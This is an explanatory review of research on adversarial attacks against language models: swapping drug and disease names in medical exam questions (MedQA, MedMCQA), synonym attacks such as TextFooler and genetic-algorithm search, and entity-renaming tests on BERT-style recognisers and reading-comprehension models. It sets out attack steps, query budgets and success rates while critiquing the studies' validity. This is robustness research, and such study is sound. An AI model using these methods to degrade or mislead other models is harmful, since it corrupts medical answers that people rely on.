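# Named entities as adversarial examples: why swapping drug and disease names can change a language model's answer

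## Background: names in medical text, multiple-choice tests and adversarial examples

A language model can answer a medical question correctly and then get it wrong after someone replaces one drug or disease name with another, even when the right answer stays the same. Researchers call a name with this effect an adversarial entity. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, describe an exam question about a 50-year-old woman with a severe headache and vomiting after a wine tasting. She has a history of depression and a vitamin D deficiency, and she takes phenelzine, an antidepressant that can raise blood pressure dangerously when combined with some foods and drinks. The question asks which of serum creatinine, temperature, creatine phosphokinase and blood pressure is most likely to be elevated.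 The model correctly picked blood pressure, but when Xian and colleagues replaced the wrong option "Creatine phosphokinase" with "Parathyroid hormone", it no longer did.

Nothing about the patient had changed. The example is a little more ambiguous than it looks, though, because a serious vitamin D deficiency tends to raise parathyroid hormone, so a doctor could argue for the new option. Blood pressure is still the better answer for a sudden headache after wine, but recognising that takes medical judgement, which a program that swaps names automatically doesn't have.

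### Entities, mentions and types

A named entity is a particular thing that text refers to by name, such as a drug, a disease, a person or a place. An entity mention is the word or phrase that names it, such as "growth hormone". An entity's type is its class, such as drug or disease.

Names in medical text do not match one to one with the things they refer to. "Hypertension" and "high blood pressure" name the same disorder, while "cold" can mean several things. *Exploiting MeSH indexing in MEDLINE to generate a data set* lists low temperature, the common cold, a bodily sensation and chronic obstructive lung disease among the possible meanings of "cold", and only the context shows which one the writer meant.

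Software that finds entities has to mark where each mention begins and ends, a task called named entity recognition, and then give the mention a type, usually using a large medical vocabulary. *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes* compares two programs that do this for doctors' notes. Xian and colleagues used a third program, scispaCy, on exam questions. They caution that an algorithm produced their labels and nobody proofread them, so some of the terms labeled as drugs or diseases may be neither.

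The types came from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine first distributed in 1991, according to *The Unified Medical Language System at 30 Years*. Its core, the Metathesaurus, merges many medical vocabularies and groups names that mean the same thing under one concept with one code. In an example from *FEDRR*, a paper on finding redundant links in such vocabularies, "Hypertension", "High blood pressure" and "Vascular Hypertensive Disorder" share the code C0020538. The 2026AA edition holds about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies, or roughly five names per concept (National Library of Medicine, 2026).

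UMLS also sorts its concepts into semantic types, and the types into 15 broad groups. *Using Literature Based Discovery to Gain Insights Into the Metabolomic Processes* explains that cardiac arrest has the type "Disease or Syndrome" and so falls in the group "Disorders". Xian and colleagues used that group for diseases and the group "Chemicals & Drugs" for drugs. The second group is so broad that swapping creatine phosphokinase, an enzyme, and parathyroid hormone counts as replacing one drug with another, even though in the phenelzine question both are substances that a laboratory measures in blood.

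RxNorm, also from the National Library of Medicine, covers only drugs. The library's *RxNorm Overview* describes it as a standard naming system for generic and branded drugs, which hospitals and pharmacies need because their computer systems use many different sets of names. A full RxNorm name for a clinical drug gives its active ingredients, strengths and dose form. RxNorm also records which names belong to the same medicine. *Automatic Identification of Individual Drugs in Death Certificates*, which collects search terms from RxNorm, gives the example of fluoxetine (the ingredient), fluoxetine hydrochloride (a more exact name, for a salt of it) and Prozac (a brand). Testers can use this record to change a drug's name in a text without changing the drug, whereas UMLS types help them replace it with a different drug.

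### The exam questions

Multiple-choice exams suit this kind of test because every question has an official answer. The question sentence is called the stem, the right option is the key, and the wrong options are the distractors. A description of a patient, which Xian and colleagues call the context, often comes before the stem. In the phenelzine question, the stem is the last sentence, which asks what is most likely to be elevated. The key is blood pressure, and the swap replaced one of the three distractors.

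Two collections of such questions supply most of the material in their study. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced one of them, MedQA, in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* It has Chinese-language parts from mainland China and Taiwan, and an English part with 12,723 questions from real and mock US medical licensing exams, all freely accessible online. For each English question, they deleted one wrong option at random, partly to stay within fair-use law, leaving one correct answer and three wrong ones. The English questions are long, averaging 116.6 tokens (words or pieces of words). Of 100 they sampled, 98 described a patient and then asked for something such as a diagnosis or treatment. Many take more than one step, such as working out what is wrong with the patient before choosing a drug.

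MedMCQA is larger and its questions are much shorter. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for those exams. The questions cover 21 subjects, have four options each and average about 12.7 tokens. Many contain little besides names. One asks which of zolmitriptan, zileuton, zolpidem and zalcitabine may serve as a sedative, and it gives no clue to the answer beyond the drug names. Pal and colleagues sorted a sample of the answers by hand and found that 22.49% were drug names.

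The difference in length affects how much of the text a swap changes. Based on average lengths, one option makes up about a ninth of a MedMCQA question and less than a thirtieth of a MedQA question.

Both datasets were hard for the models of their day. The best system that Jin and colleagues built in 2020 scored 36.7% on MedQA's English questions, where random guessing would score 25%. The best that Pal and colleagues tried in 2022 scored 47% on MedMCQA. Those scores are now out of date, but the questions are still in use. *MedMASLab* (2026) runs its experiments mainly on the US part of MedQA, and *Medmarks* (2026) includes MedMCQA in its set of medical tests.

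### How a model reads a name and picks an option

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. Common words usually have their own token, but the tokenizer splits rare names into fragments. For example, "phenelzine" might become "phen", "el" and "zine", though the exact split varies by model. SciBERT, an older model for scientific text that Pal and colleagues tested, has a list of about 30,000 tokens. Newer models have longer lists, but none has nearly as many tokens as the 18 million names in UMLS.

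The model then works with numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and training arranges these lists so that texts with related meanings lie close together. Embeddings make it possible to measure how far apart two names are. Xian and colleagues use the cosine distance, which for a key with embedding **k** and another name with embedding **e** is

h(k, e) = 1 − (**k** · **e**) / (‖**k**‖ ‖**e**‖).

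The distance is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and grows as the directions diverge. The researchers computed it with a separate embedding program, so it measures how related two names are in that program's embeddings, which may differ from how the model under test represents them.

The way models choose an option has changed since 2020, which affects what a swapped distractor can do. The neural systems of Jin and colleagues scored each option separately, using the question and passages from medical textbooks, and chose the option with the highest score. If the passages stay the same, a new distractor in such a system doesn't change the correct option's score, so it can cause an error only by scoring higher than the correct option.

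Xian and colleagues instead use a single prompt containing an instruction to answer without explanation, the patient's case, the stem, the four lettered options and a space for the answer. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token and, in the setting they used, outputs the most probable one. Because the model computes its answer from text that includes every option, changing a name in one option can shift the relative probabilities of two unchanged options. In one of their examples, about a man with chest pain, they changed a drug in option C and the model's answer moved from B, which was correct, to D.

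### Adversarial examples and how testers count them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model that answered correctly now answers wrongly, although the tester knows the correct answer to the altered input. For distractors, Xian and colleagues make this exact. A question consists of a context C, a stem S, a set of distractors D and a key k. Let D′ be the same set with one distractor replaced, and let f stand for the option the model chooses. The new distractor is adversarial if

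f(C, S, D, k) = k and f(C, S, D′, k) ≠ k.

It does not matter which wrong option the model chooses. The definition assumes that k is still the best answer once D′ is in place, and the vitamin D deficiency in the phenelzine question makes that assumption somewhat less certain.

Testers differ in how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, they can send it text and read the reply but cannot inspect the numbers inside it. Anyone who uses a commercial chatbot has this kind of access. Xian and colleagues used even less information in their attacks, relying only on the option the model chose and not on the probabilities it assigned to the options.

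A tester also has a query budget, which is the number of times they may question the model about one item. Many earlier attacks on text needed hundreds or thousands of queries per item. Xian and colleagues had more than 2,300 drug names and 9,800 disease names to choose from, but mostly limited themselves to one or eight queries and used embedding distances to decide which names to try. A larger budget finds more failures even when names are picked at random, so a success rate means little without the budget. With random disease names, the success rate against Flan-T5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters, rose from 23.8% with one query per MedMCQA question to 47.1% with eight.

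The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which a swap turns a correct answer into a wrong one. To work out how much accuracy a model loses, one has to know which questions count as attacked. Take JSL-MedLM3-8Bv2, a medical model from the company John Snow Labs. It answered 77.1% of the MedQA disease questions correctly before any swap, and with one query per question the attack reached a success rate of 18.5%. If that rate covers only the questions the model had answered correctly, the accuracy that remains is

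0.771 × (1 − 0.185) ≈ 0.63,

a loss of about 14 percentage points. If it covered all the questions, the loss would be the full 18.5 points and the accuracy would be 0.771 − 0.185 ≈ 0.59.

Xian and colleagues don't say which of the two they mean, but their results rule out the second, a share of all questions. Flan-T5-xl answered only 26.1% of the MedMCQA disease questions correctly before any swap, so it could not have lost correct answers on 31.8% of all questions, the highest success rate they report for it there with one query. A share of correctly answered questions also fits the definition, which requires a correct answer before the swap. Flan-T5-xl scored barely above guessing, so many of the correct answers it lost were probably lucky guesses.

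In one of their printed examples, however, the model was already wrong before the swap. A man has the signs of an opioid overdose and should be given naloxone, but the model chose phentolamine before the swap and methadone after it. If the success rates include cases like this, they count changes between wrong answers as well as changes from right to wrong, and the figure of 0.63 no longer follows from them.

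## How swapping a name differs from swapping a word

Before Xian and colleagues' work, most attacks on text changed ordinary words by misspelling them or replacing them with synonyms. The idea came from image recognition, where slightly altering many pixels can fool a model while people see the same picture. Text has no equivalent, since readers can see any changed word and a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers therefore settled for changes that preserve meaning. If a film review means the same as before, it is still as positive or negative as it was, so a model that changes its classification has made a mistake.

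### How word-level attacks work

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked two models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative. The other performed textual entailment, which means classifying whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The first model rated a review describing terrible acting and a terrible plot as negative with 78% confidence. After the researchers changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters", the model rated the review positive with 59.8% confidence. In an entailment example, replacing "runner" with "racer" changed the second model's answer from "follows" to "contradicts".

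Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack whose steps are easier to follow. (Di Jin, its first author, also led the team that built MedQA.) It works like this:

1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the right label drops. If F_Y(X) is the model's confidence in label Y for text X, and X∖w is the text without word w, the importance of w is I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w). When the deletion changes the label, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new label. It skips words such as "the" and "when".
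2. **List synonyms.** For the most important word, the program looks up as many as 50 close neighbours in an embedding that places synonyms near each other and opposites far apart. It keeps those with the same part of speech.
3. **Check the sentence.** It puts each candidate into the text and compares the result with the original, using a separate embedding for whole sentences. Candidates that fall below a similarity threshold drop out.
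4. **Test the model.** If any remaining candidate changes the label, the program picks the one that leaves the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

The program keeps replacements that only partly succeed, so small effects can add up over several words. Against BERT, a language model from 2018, TextFooler cut accuracy on long film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. It needed an average of 1,134 queries per review. Much of the drop in accuracy came from the ranking. On a set of shorter reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with the ranking, but only to 68.3% when the program picked words at random.

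Alzantot and colleagues searched differently, with a genetic algorithm. Their program keeps 60 altered versions of a text and combines them into new ones for up to 20 rounds. For each new version, it picks two existing ones, favouring those that already push the model towards the wrong label. It takes each word from one or the other at random, then swaps one more word. To choose the replacement, it considers eight neighbours of the old word and keeps the four that best fit the context according to a language model. The attack succeeded on 97% of the film reviews and 70% of the entailment examples. The researchers attribute the difference to length, because the entailment sentences they could edit averaged nine words.

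Both groups asked people whether the altered texts still deserved their original labels, and for film reviews about 92% of the answers agreed. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) suspected that people call two sentences similar when only a few words differ. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, they asked the stricter question of whether the changes had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot and colleagues 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues thought a valid example should reach. TextFooler had turned one "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and a model that calls the second version negative is arguably right. When Morris and colleagues tightened the checks to match human judgement, the attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under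 20%.

Synonym attacks of this kind are still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) also uses a genetic algorithm, and one of its two stated aims is to keep the altered text as close to the original as possible.

### Five differences

*TextAttack* (2020), a software library for running such attacks, breaks each one down into a search method, a way of replacing words and a list of constraints, all of which change when the attack swaps names rather than ordinary words.

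**Places and candidates.** A film review of 215 words has dozens of places to edit, with at most 50 candidate replacements at each. In the exam questions, Xian and colleagues replace one name in one wrong option, but they have more than a thousand names to choose from. Ranking the places hardly matters here, so they replace the drug or disease in the wrong options that is closest to the correct answer in the embedding space. The hard part is choosing the new name, which they do with a sampling formula explained in a later section. The new name also has to change the answer by itself, since no second swap can add to its effect.

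A synonym attack usually replaces one word with another. Names such as "acquired immunodeficiency syndrome" only make sense as a unit, so a program has to replace the whole name, often with one of a different length. *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) compares two ways of altering a sentence about a patient who took clozapine, an antipsychotic, and had a history of pulmonary eosinophilia, a lung disorder. A tool that guesses one word at a time changed the disorder to "pulmonary disease" and the drug to "hydrochloride", which is part of many drug names but is not a drug. Mondal's program looked up each name in a medical vocabulary and produced "Loeffler Syndrome" and "clozapinum".

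Two biomedical experts found Mondal's altered texts more natural than TextFooler's, with average scores of 4.56 and 3.55 out of 5 on one of the two datasets. Mondal's program also misspells words and replaces ordinary ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handling names properly. A vocabulary lookup can also return an inexact synonym. Many doctors, for example, use "Loeffler syndrome" only for one short-lived form of pulmonary eosinophilia.

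A type-consistent substitution only requires the new name to have the same type as the old one, not to be a synonym. Xian and colleagues adapted an existing synonym attack, DiscreteZOO, to names. The original attack considered only candidates above a similarity threshold, and the success rate rose greatly when they turned the threshold off.

Swapping a name can greatly change the meaning of a question. One question used by Xian and colleagues describes a 70-year-old woman who may have osteomalacia, a softening of the bones that often comes from a lack of vitamin D, and asks which test would confirm it. All four options were forms of vitamin D, and the model correctly chose 25-hydroxyvitamin D. When the researchers replaced "Dietary vitamin D2" with "Stiripentol", an epilepsy drug, the model changed its answer to pre-vitamin D3. No synonym attack would allow that swap. If anything, the swap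 makes the question easier for a student, because stiripentol is obviously out of place.

**Validity.** Synonym attacks rely on the assumption that keeping a text's meaning also keeps the right answer, which is not always true. Morris and colleagues give the example of a task in which a model has to tell modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right label. Jin and colleagues found a similar problem in TextFooler's output, where "girl" came up as a near synonym of "kid". If a kid with a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is.

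An attack on names requires that the key remain the best answer, rather than using text similarity as a stand-in for that condition. This is the right condition for an exam question, but it is harder for a program to check than text similarity. Xian and colleagues report that "diabetes" can be a successful distractor when the key is "diabetes II", meaning type 2 diabetes. But anyone with type 2 diabetes has diabetes, so the new option is true but less specific than the key.

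Another example breaks the condition completely. In the question about which of four drugs may serve as a sedative, the swap replaced zolpidem, the correct answer, with N-acetylglucosamine, a sugar compound sold as a supplement. The other three options treat migraine, asthma and HIV, so no correct answer remained when the model switched to the migraine drug.

### Why automatic checks miss these swaps

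Grammar checkers stop some clumsy synonym swaps. LanguageTool, which Morris and colleagues used, combines thousands of hand-written rules with statistics on unusual word sequences and commonly confused words. A checker like this could flag the error in "A grates, lanky flick", which TextFooler made from "A grating, emaciated flick". Swapping one drug name for another in a list of options replaces a noun with a noun, so the grammar stays intact. The statistical checks might flag a rare name, but they would also flag many of the names in the original questions. Xian and colleagues also expect grammar checks to catch few of their edits, though they did not measure this.

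A similarity threshold that compares the old name with the new one blocks many valid swaps, because two drugs can both be wrong answers without being close in meaning, while a threshold that compares whole texts allows nearly every swap. Xian and colleagues compared full prompts before and after successful swaps and found average similarities between about 0.90 and 1.00, on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages were somewhat lower for MedMCQA, where one option makes up more of the text.

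Jin and colleagues' results suggest why the scores stay so high. The share of words that TextFooler changed accounted for 94% of the variation in the similarity score across their classification tests and 97% across their entailment tests. Because the score mostly reflected how much of the text had changed, a swap of one name in a long case description will score well whether or not the answer has changed.

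### Kinds of swap and the correct response to each

A robust model should keep its answer after some name swaps and change it after others, depending on what the new name refers to and where it appears.

| Kind of swap | What the tester changes | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Same-referent swap | A name, to another name for the same thing | Give the same answer |
| Different-referent swap in a wrong option | A distractor, to another thing of the same type | Choose the same key, as long as the new option is also wrong |
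| Consistent renaming | One name, everywhere in the passage, question and answer | Give the new name wherever the old one was the answer |
| Changed fact | A disease or drug in the case description | Work out the case again, since the answer may change |
| Invented name | A name, to one that refers to nothing | Use the rest of the text and claim no knowledge of the name |

In an invented question, a patient with stomach ulcers needs a painkiller, and the options are acetaminophen, ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin. The correct answer is acetaminophen. The other three are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, or NSAIDs, which relieve pain by blocking enzymes that also help protect the stomach lining, so they can make ulcers worse or cause them to bleed.

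Replacing ibuprofen with Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, is a valid same-referent swap. The patient, the drugs and the correct answer stay the same, so a model that changes its answer has either failed to connect the two names or reacted to something else about the brand name. Later tests with brand names, discussed below, found such errors. Replacing naproxen with Advil would be a poorer test. Acetaminophen would still be right, but two options would now name the same drug, and a test-taker who noticed could rule out both without knowing anything about ulcers.

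Replacing naproxen with ketorolac is a valid different-referent swap. Ketorolac is another NSAID, and particularly hard on the stomach, so it's at least as wrong an answer as naproxen. Because the names aren't synonyms, a model needs to know something about ketorolac, or be confident enough that acetaminophen is right, to answer correctly.

Replacing naproxen with Tylenol would also pass a program's checks, because Tylenol is a drug and the text as a whole barely changes. But Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, which is the key, so the question now has two right answers and a model that picks Tylenol has made no mistake. Xian and colleagues remove the key from the list of candidates, but this does not prevent the problem when the list also holds other names for the same drug. If Tylenol replaced acetaminophen instead of naproxen, the swap would be valid, because the key would still name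 the right drug.

RxNorm records which brand belongs to which ingredient, so checking it could catch the Tylenol problem but not the codeine one. Codeine is a different drug, an opioid that doesn't damage the stomach lining as NSAIDs do. Acetaminophen is the better first choice for mild pain, but if the question is only which drug is safe for the stomach, codeine is a defensible answer. Someone with medical training has to read the exact wording of the question stem to decide.

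Changing a fact about the patient is riskier still. If the patient has liver failure instead of stomach ulcers, the original reason for avoiding NSAIDs is gone, but acetaminophen now calls for caution because high doses can damage the liver. The correct answer may change, but it's not obvious to what, because NSAIDs are also dangerous in liver failure and doctors sometimes still give acetaminophen at a reduced dose. If the patient has advanced kidney disease instead, acetaminophen would normally remain the best of the four options. Both edits replace one disease with another, so checking that the entity types match can't separate them. A tester can count a changed answer as an error only after working out the new correct answer, and a model that gives the old answer every time may have ignored the new diagnosis.

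An invented name works best as a distractor. If "Brenduvic" replaces naproxen, a model can still choose acetaminophen, the only option it has good reason to think safe, but nobody can know the answer if Brenduvic replaces acetaminophen. Invented names can also contain hints, such as an ending that signals a drug class. A later section covers these hints.

Consistent renaming needs a question whose answer comes from a supplied passage, as in reading comprehension. Replacing acetaminophen with ketorolac everywhere in the painkiller question would make the answer key wrong, because that answer depends on what the drugs do. Suppose instead that a passage reports that patients who took naproxen had fewer headaches than patients who took ibuprofen, and the question asks which drug the group with fewer headaches took. If a tester changes naproxen to ketorolac throughout, the answer becomes ketorolac,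 and a reader can see this without knowing any pharmacology. In symbols, if r is the renaming and a(Q) is the right answer to question Q, then a(r(Q)) = r(a(Q)). A valid swap in a wrong option, by contrast, leaves the right answer unchanged.

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, tested this with the names of people, organisations and places. In their example, they replace a person's name with "Michael", taken from the answer to another test question, with "Ashvith", from a database of names, or with "Uqlcs", a random string. They drew names at random and averaged the results, without searching for the most damaging ones. On SQuAD, where human annotators had marked each answer in its passage, BERT's share of exactly correct answers fell from 81.2% to 78.8% with database names and to 76.9% with random strings. On TriviaQA,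 it fell from 73.4% to 50.4% and 25.4% respectively.

Siro and Ajayi (2023) ran a similar test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* with African names of six types, including countries, cities and nationalities. Names of people were the hardest for the models, whereas Yan and colleagues had found that place names were.

The large drop on TriviaQA is harder to interpret than the small one on SQuAD. TriviaQA's questions were paired automatically with web text that contains the answer but may not support it. Yan and colleagues suspect that models trained on such pairs learn to rely less on the passage and more on what they know about a name, for instance that Jack Higgins is a British author. But the test questions were paired with text in the same way. If a passage never says that Higgins is British, nobody could find the answer from the text after the renaming,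 so some of the lost accuracy may come from questions that the renaming made unanswerable.

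## How names were found to work as adversarial perturbations

In the main early experiments on swapped names, from 2021 to 2023, researchers tested models that find names in text, label table columns, answer questions about a passage or classify medical sentences. They did not use exam questions. Most of the models were BERT or its relatives, which are small by today's standards. The researchers had further trained each model on thousands or tens of thousands of labelled examples of a single task, so it had seen only a limited set of names paired with correct answers.

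### Recognising what kind of thing a name refers to

In named entity recognition, replacing one drug name with another leaves the correct label unchanged, even if the new sentence is false. If "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of China", the last word still names a country. Swaps are therefore easier to check in this task than in an exam question, where the new option may be correct.

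Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, used such swaps to test how much BERT relies on a name and how much on the words around it. (Araujo and colleagues had already tested medical name recognition with misspellings and synonyms; a later section covers these tests.) *Breaking BERT* took about 500 sentences from each of four collections. For each name that BERT had labelled correctly, it drew 50 names of the same type at random from the collection, dropped any that changed the sentence too much according to a sentence embedding, and tried the rest. The attack succeeded if at least one caused BERT to miss the name or give it the wrong type.

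In a second attack, the program kept the name and replaced the words around it with synonyms, much as TextFooler does. The success rates, averaged over three training runs of BERT, were:

| Collection | What the labels mark | Name replaced | Surrounding words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | People, places, organisations, other | 97.5% | 36.3% |
| W-NUT 2017 | Unusual names in online discussions | 89.5% | 42.2% |
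| NCBI disease | Diseases | 99.2% | 20.2% |
| BC5CDR | Diseases and chemicals | 99.4% | 38.8% |

Further training on scientific text didn't protect the models from name swaps. The swaps also succeeded more than 99% of the time against BioBERT and SciBERT, two versions of BERT for biomedical and scientific writing.

Dirkson and colleagues take this to mean that BERT cannot recognise a name from its context alone, but the numbers support a weaker claim. With 50 attempts, the program needs only one name that works. If every name had the same independent chance p of fooling the model, the chance that at least one of the 50 works would be

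1 − (1 − p)^50,

which is already about 99% when p is 0.09. BERT could have labelled nine out of ten new names correctly and still have produced the results in the table. The real chances surely vary from sentence to sentence, so this is only a rough guide. The gap between the two attacks is better evidence that names matter more than context, because the second attack also had many attempts, with up to 50 synonyms for each word. Even so, a synonym is a milder change than a different name.

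The researchers also found that the names that fooled the model were rarer in the training data than the names they replaced, except in CoNLL-2003. This fits the idea that BERT had memorised common names, but the original names would tend to be common anyway, because common names appear in many sentences. If the list of candidates contained each name once, a random candidate would usually be rarer than the original whether it fooled the model or not. Comparing successful candidates with unsuccessful ones would have been a fairer test. Rarity also can't be the only cause, since models trained on CoNLL-2003 failed when "New York" became "NEW YORK".

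Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *RockNER*, avoided searching for a damaging name in each sentence. They worked with OntoNotes, a large collection of English text with names of many types, and built a dictionary of replacements in three steps:

1. **Link the name.** A program matches each name in the text to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of entities. "Beijing" leads to the entry for the city.
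2. **Find its class.** The database gives a narrow class for the entry, in this case "big city".
3. **Collect others.** The program retrieves more members of that class, such as Bari in Italy.

For people, they combined first, middle and last names instead. They obtained 279,290 replacements from 7,433 original names, then used randomly chosen ones to replace about 93% of the names in the test text. The narrow classes kept the swaps more sensible than broad types would have. Dirkson and colleagues had only the broad type "location" for places, and in one case their program replaced "U.S." with "Tavildara", a village in Tajikistan.

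The best model, a version of RoBERTa, had an F1 score of 92.4 on the original text. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of real names that it finds. Replacing the names lowered the score to 63.4, while changing only the other words lowered it to 87.2. An older model trained only on OntoNotes fell from 84.6 to 40.5 with new names. Far fewer of the words in the new names occurred in the training data. For countries, cities and states, the share fell from about 76% to 17%.

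According to a footnote in the paper, Lin and colleagues gave the models each candidate name by itself, as a whole sentence, and kept only the names that the models labelled wrongly. The random draws behind these scores therefore came from a list already selected to be difficult. If the models could not identify these names in isolation, many of the labels that RoBERTa still got right must have come from the surrounding words. This counts against the researchers' conclusion that models memorise names instead of reasoning from context.

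Some of the counted errors are also debatable. After one swap, a person works "on the 12th floor of Jim Henson Company Lot". The model labelled "Jim Henson Company" as an organisation, which it is, but the answer key labels all of "Jim Henson Company Lot" as a facility.

Tables are a more extreme case, because a column of names has no sentence around it. *Adversarial Attacks on Tables with Entity Swap* (Koleva, Ringsquandl and Tresp, 2023) tested TURL, a model for tables, on identifying the types of things a column contains. For example, the correct types for a column of players' names are "athlete" and "person". TURL received the names but not the column's heading.

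Their program first hid each name in turn and measured how much the model's scores for the right types dropped. It then replaced the most important names with others of the same class, choosing the name whose embedding was least similar to the original's. Dirkson and colleagues did the opposite, picking the successful name that kept the sentence most similar. In one swap, they replaced the epilepsy drug clonazepam with the closely related lorazepam.

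Koleva and colleagues used replacement names that were absent from the training data. TURL's F1 score fell from 88.9 to 83.4 when 20% of the names in a column were replaced, and to 26.5 when all of them were. Choosing the least similar names lowered the score more than choosing at random. Ranking the names by importance added only about 3 points to the drop. In Dirkson and colleagues' synonym attack on CoNLL-2003, by contrast, ranking the words raised the success rate from 9.5% to 37.3%.

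Koleva and colleagues had reason to expect a model to do worse on new names. In WikiTables, the dataset they used, 61% of the people in the test tables also appeared in the training tables, as did 81% of the sports teams. For 15 of the types, every name in the test tables also appeared in the training tables. A model could score well on this test by memorizing each name's type, so the original score of 88.9 is weak evidence of how well the tested model would handle new names.

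The failures in these tests were often omissions. With a fifth of the names replaced, TURL found only 77.8% of the correct types, down from 87.2%, though 90.3% of the types it assigned were still right, almost the same as before. In BC5CDR, about 86% of BERT's errors after a name swap were names it missed, and the rest were names it labeled with the wrong type.

### Reading a passage with new names

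In the renaming tests described above, Yan and colleagues used database names, random strings, and names from other answers in the same test to separate two possible causes of the lost accuracy. Any new name breaks the link to facts the model has learned about the old one. Database names and random strings are also unfamiliar, whereas names from other answers are about as familiar as the originals.

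On TriviaQA, swapping in names from the same test lowered BERT's share of exactly correct answers by 14 points, to 59.0%. That drop therefore comes mostly from breaking the link to known facts, while the further drops with database names and random strings come from unfamiliarity. On SQuAD, names from the test lowered the score as much as names from the database, so ordinary unfamiliar names added nothing to the loss.

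The distinction between relying on what was learned about names and handling unfamiliar ones badly also helps to explain differences between models. RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a relative of BERT trained to fill in whole missing phrases, both lost about 11 points on TriviaQA when names were replaced with others from the same test. With random strings, RoBERTa scored 35.6% and SpanBERT 51.9%. SpanBERT relied just as much on what it had learned about names, but handled unfamiliar ones better. The larger versions of all three models mostly lost about as much as the smaller ones, so size did little for either problem.

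Models may struggle with unfamiliar names partly because they don't recognise them as names. Yan and colleagues trained a separate name recogniser on SQuAD passages and applied it to the renamed answers. It recognised 84.4% of the original place names but only 43.2% of those from a database. For organisations, the figures were 60.1% and 49.2%. This matches their finding that new place names were the hardest for the question-answering models.

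The renaming wasn't always correct. When the researchers checked 30 TriviaQA examples for each type of name, they judged 86.7% of the substitutions for people to be accurate and 96.7% of those for places and organisations. Errors on this scale could not explain the 23-point loss on TriviaQA, but they could explain much of the 2.4 points that BERT lost on SQuAD with database names.

Siro and Ajayi extended the method to SQuAD2.0, a version of SQuAD in which about half the test questions have no answer in the passage, so a model should decline to answer them. Of the most frequent cities and countries in the data, 90% were in Europe or the Americas. Siro and Ajayi replaced the original names with African names from Wikidata in the passages, questions, answers and titles. The share of exactly correct responses fell from 80.8% to 79.3% for the large version of BERT, and by 3.5 and 3.9 points for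 the large versions of two newer models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, respectively.

BERT's overall drop was small because its scores moved in opposite directions on the two halves of the test. On questions with an answer, it fell from 79.4% to 71.5%. On questions without one, it rose from 82.3% to 87.1%, apparently because BERT declined to answer more often when the names were unfamiliar. These are omissions again, but they count as correct when a question has no answer.

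Two of Siro and Ajayi's conclusions don't fit their own numbers. They write that large models are affected less than small ones, but the large version of each model lost slightly more than the small version (3.5 points against 2.3 for RoBERTa). They also write that people's names are the hardest type. But when they kept the original names for one type and swapped the other five, BERT's score recovered most with organisations (to 80.6%), followed by locations (80.2%) and people (80.1%). These differences are small, and keeping the original city names lowered the score, so the test can't really settle which type is hardest.

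The experiment also cannot show that African names in particular caused the loss, because Siro and Ajayi did not make the same swaps with, say, unfamiliar European names. Some swaps also made the text odd. A passage about the Normans, who gave their name to Normandy in France, became one about the Aremu, who gave their name to "Nairobi", a region in Nigeria. The new names do not resemble each other as "Normans" and "Normandy" do, and Nairobi is in Kenya, not Nigeria.

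Yan and colleagues put names from several places into the same questions, so their data are better suited to comparing names of different origins. On TriviaQA questions about people, BERT scored 54.6% with American names, 56.1% with French, 51.9% with Indian, 48.8% with Arabic and 44.8% with Chinese. SpanBERT's scores varied less, from 65.2% with Chinese names to 69.1% with American names. Among American first names, Yan and colleagues found no sign that common names were easier than uncommon ones.

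### Synonyms in medical sentences

The experiments so far changed which thing a text was about. Mondal instead replaced drug and disease names with synonyms, which were supposed to refer to the same thing. Mondal attacked six models on the task of deciding whether a sentence reports a harmful effect of a drug. The sentences came from two collections, one of Twitter posts.

The program, BBAEG, ranks the words of a sentence in the same way as TextFooler. It then works down the list and applies up to three kinds of change to each word:

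1. **Synonyms.** For the name of a drug or disease, the program tries synonyms from a medical database. For any other word, it takes suggestions from BERT and keeps those that fit the part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough in meaning.
2. **Misspellings.** If no synonym changes the model's answer, the program moves letters around or adds characters, turning "clozapine" into "clpazoine", for instance.
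3. **Numbers.** If that fails too, it writes digits out as words, so "21-year-old" becomes "twenty-one-year-old".

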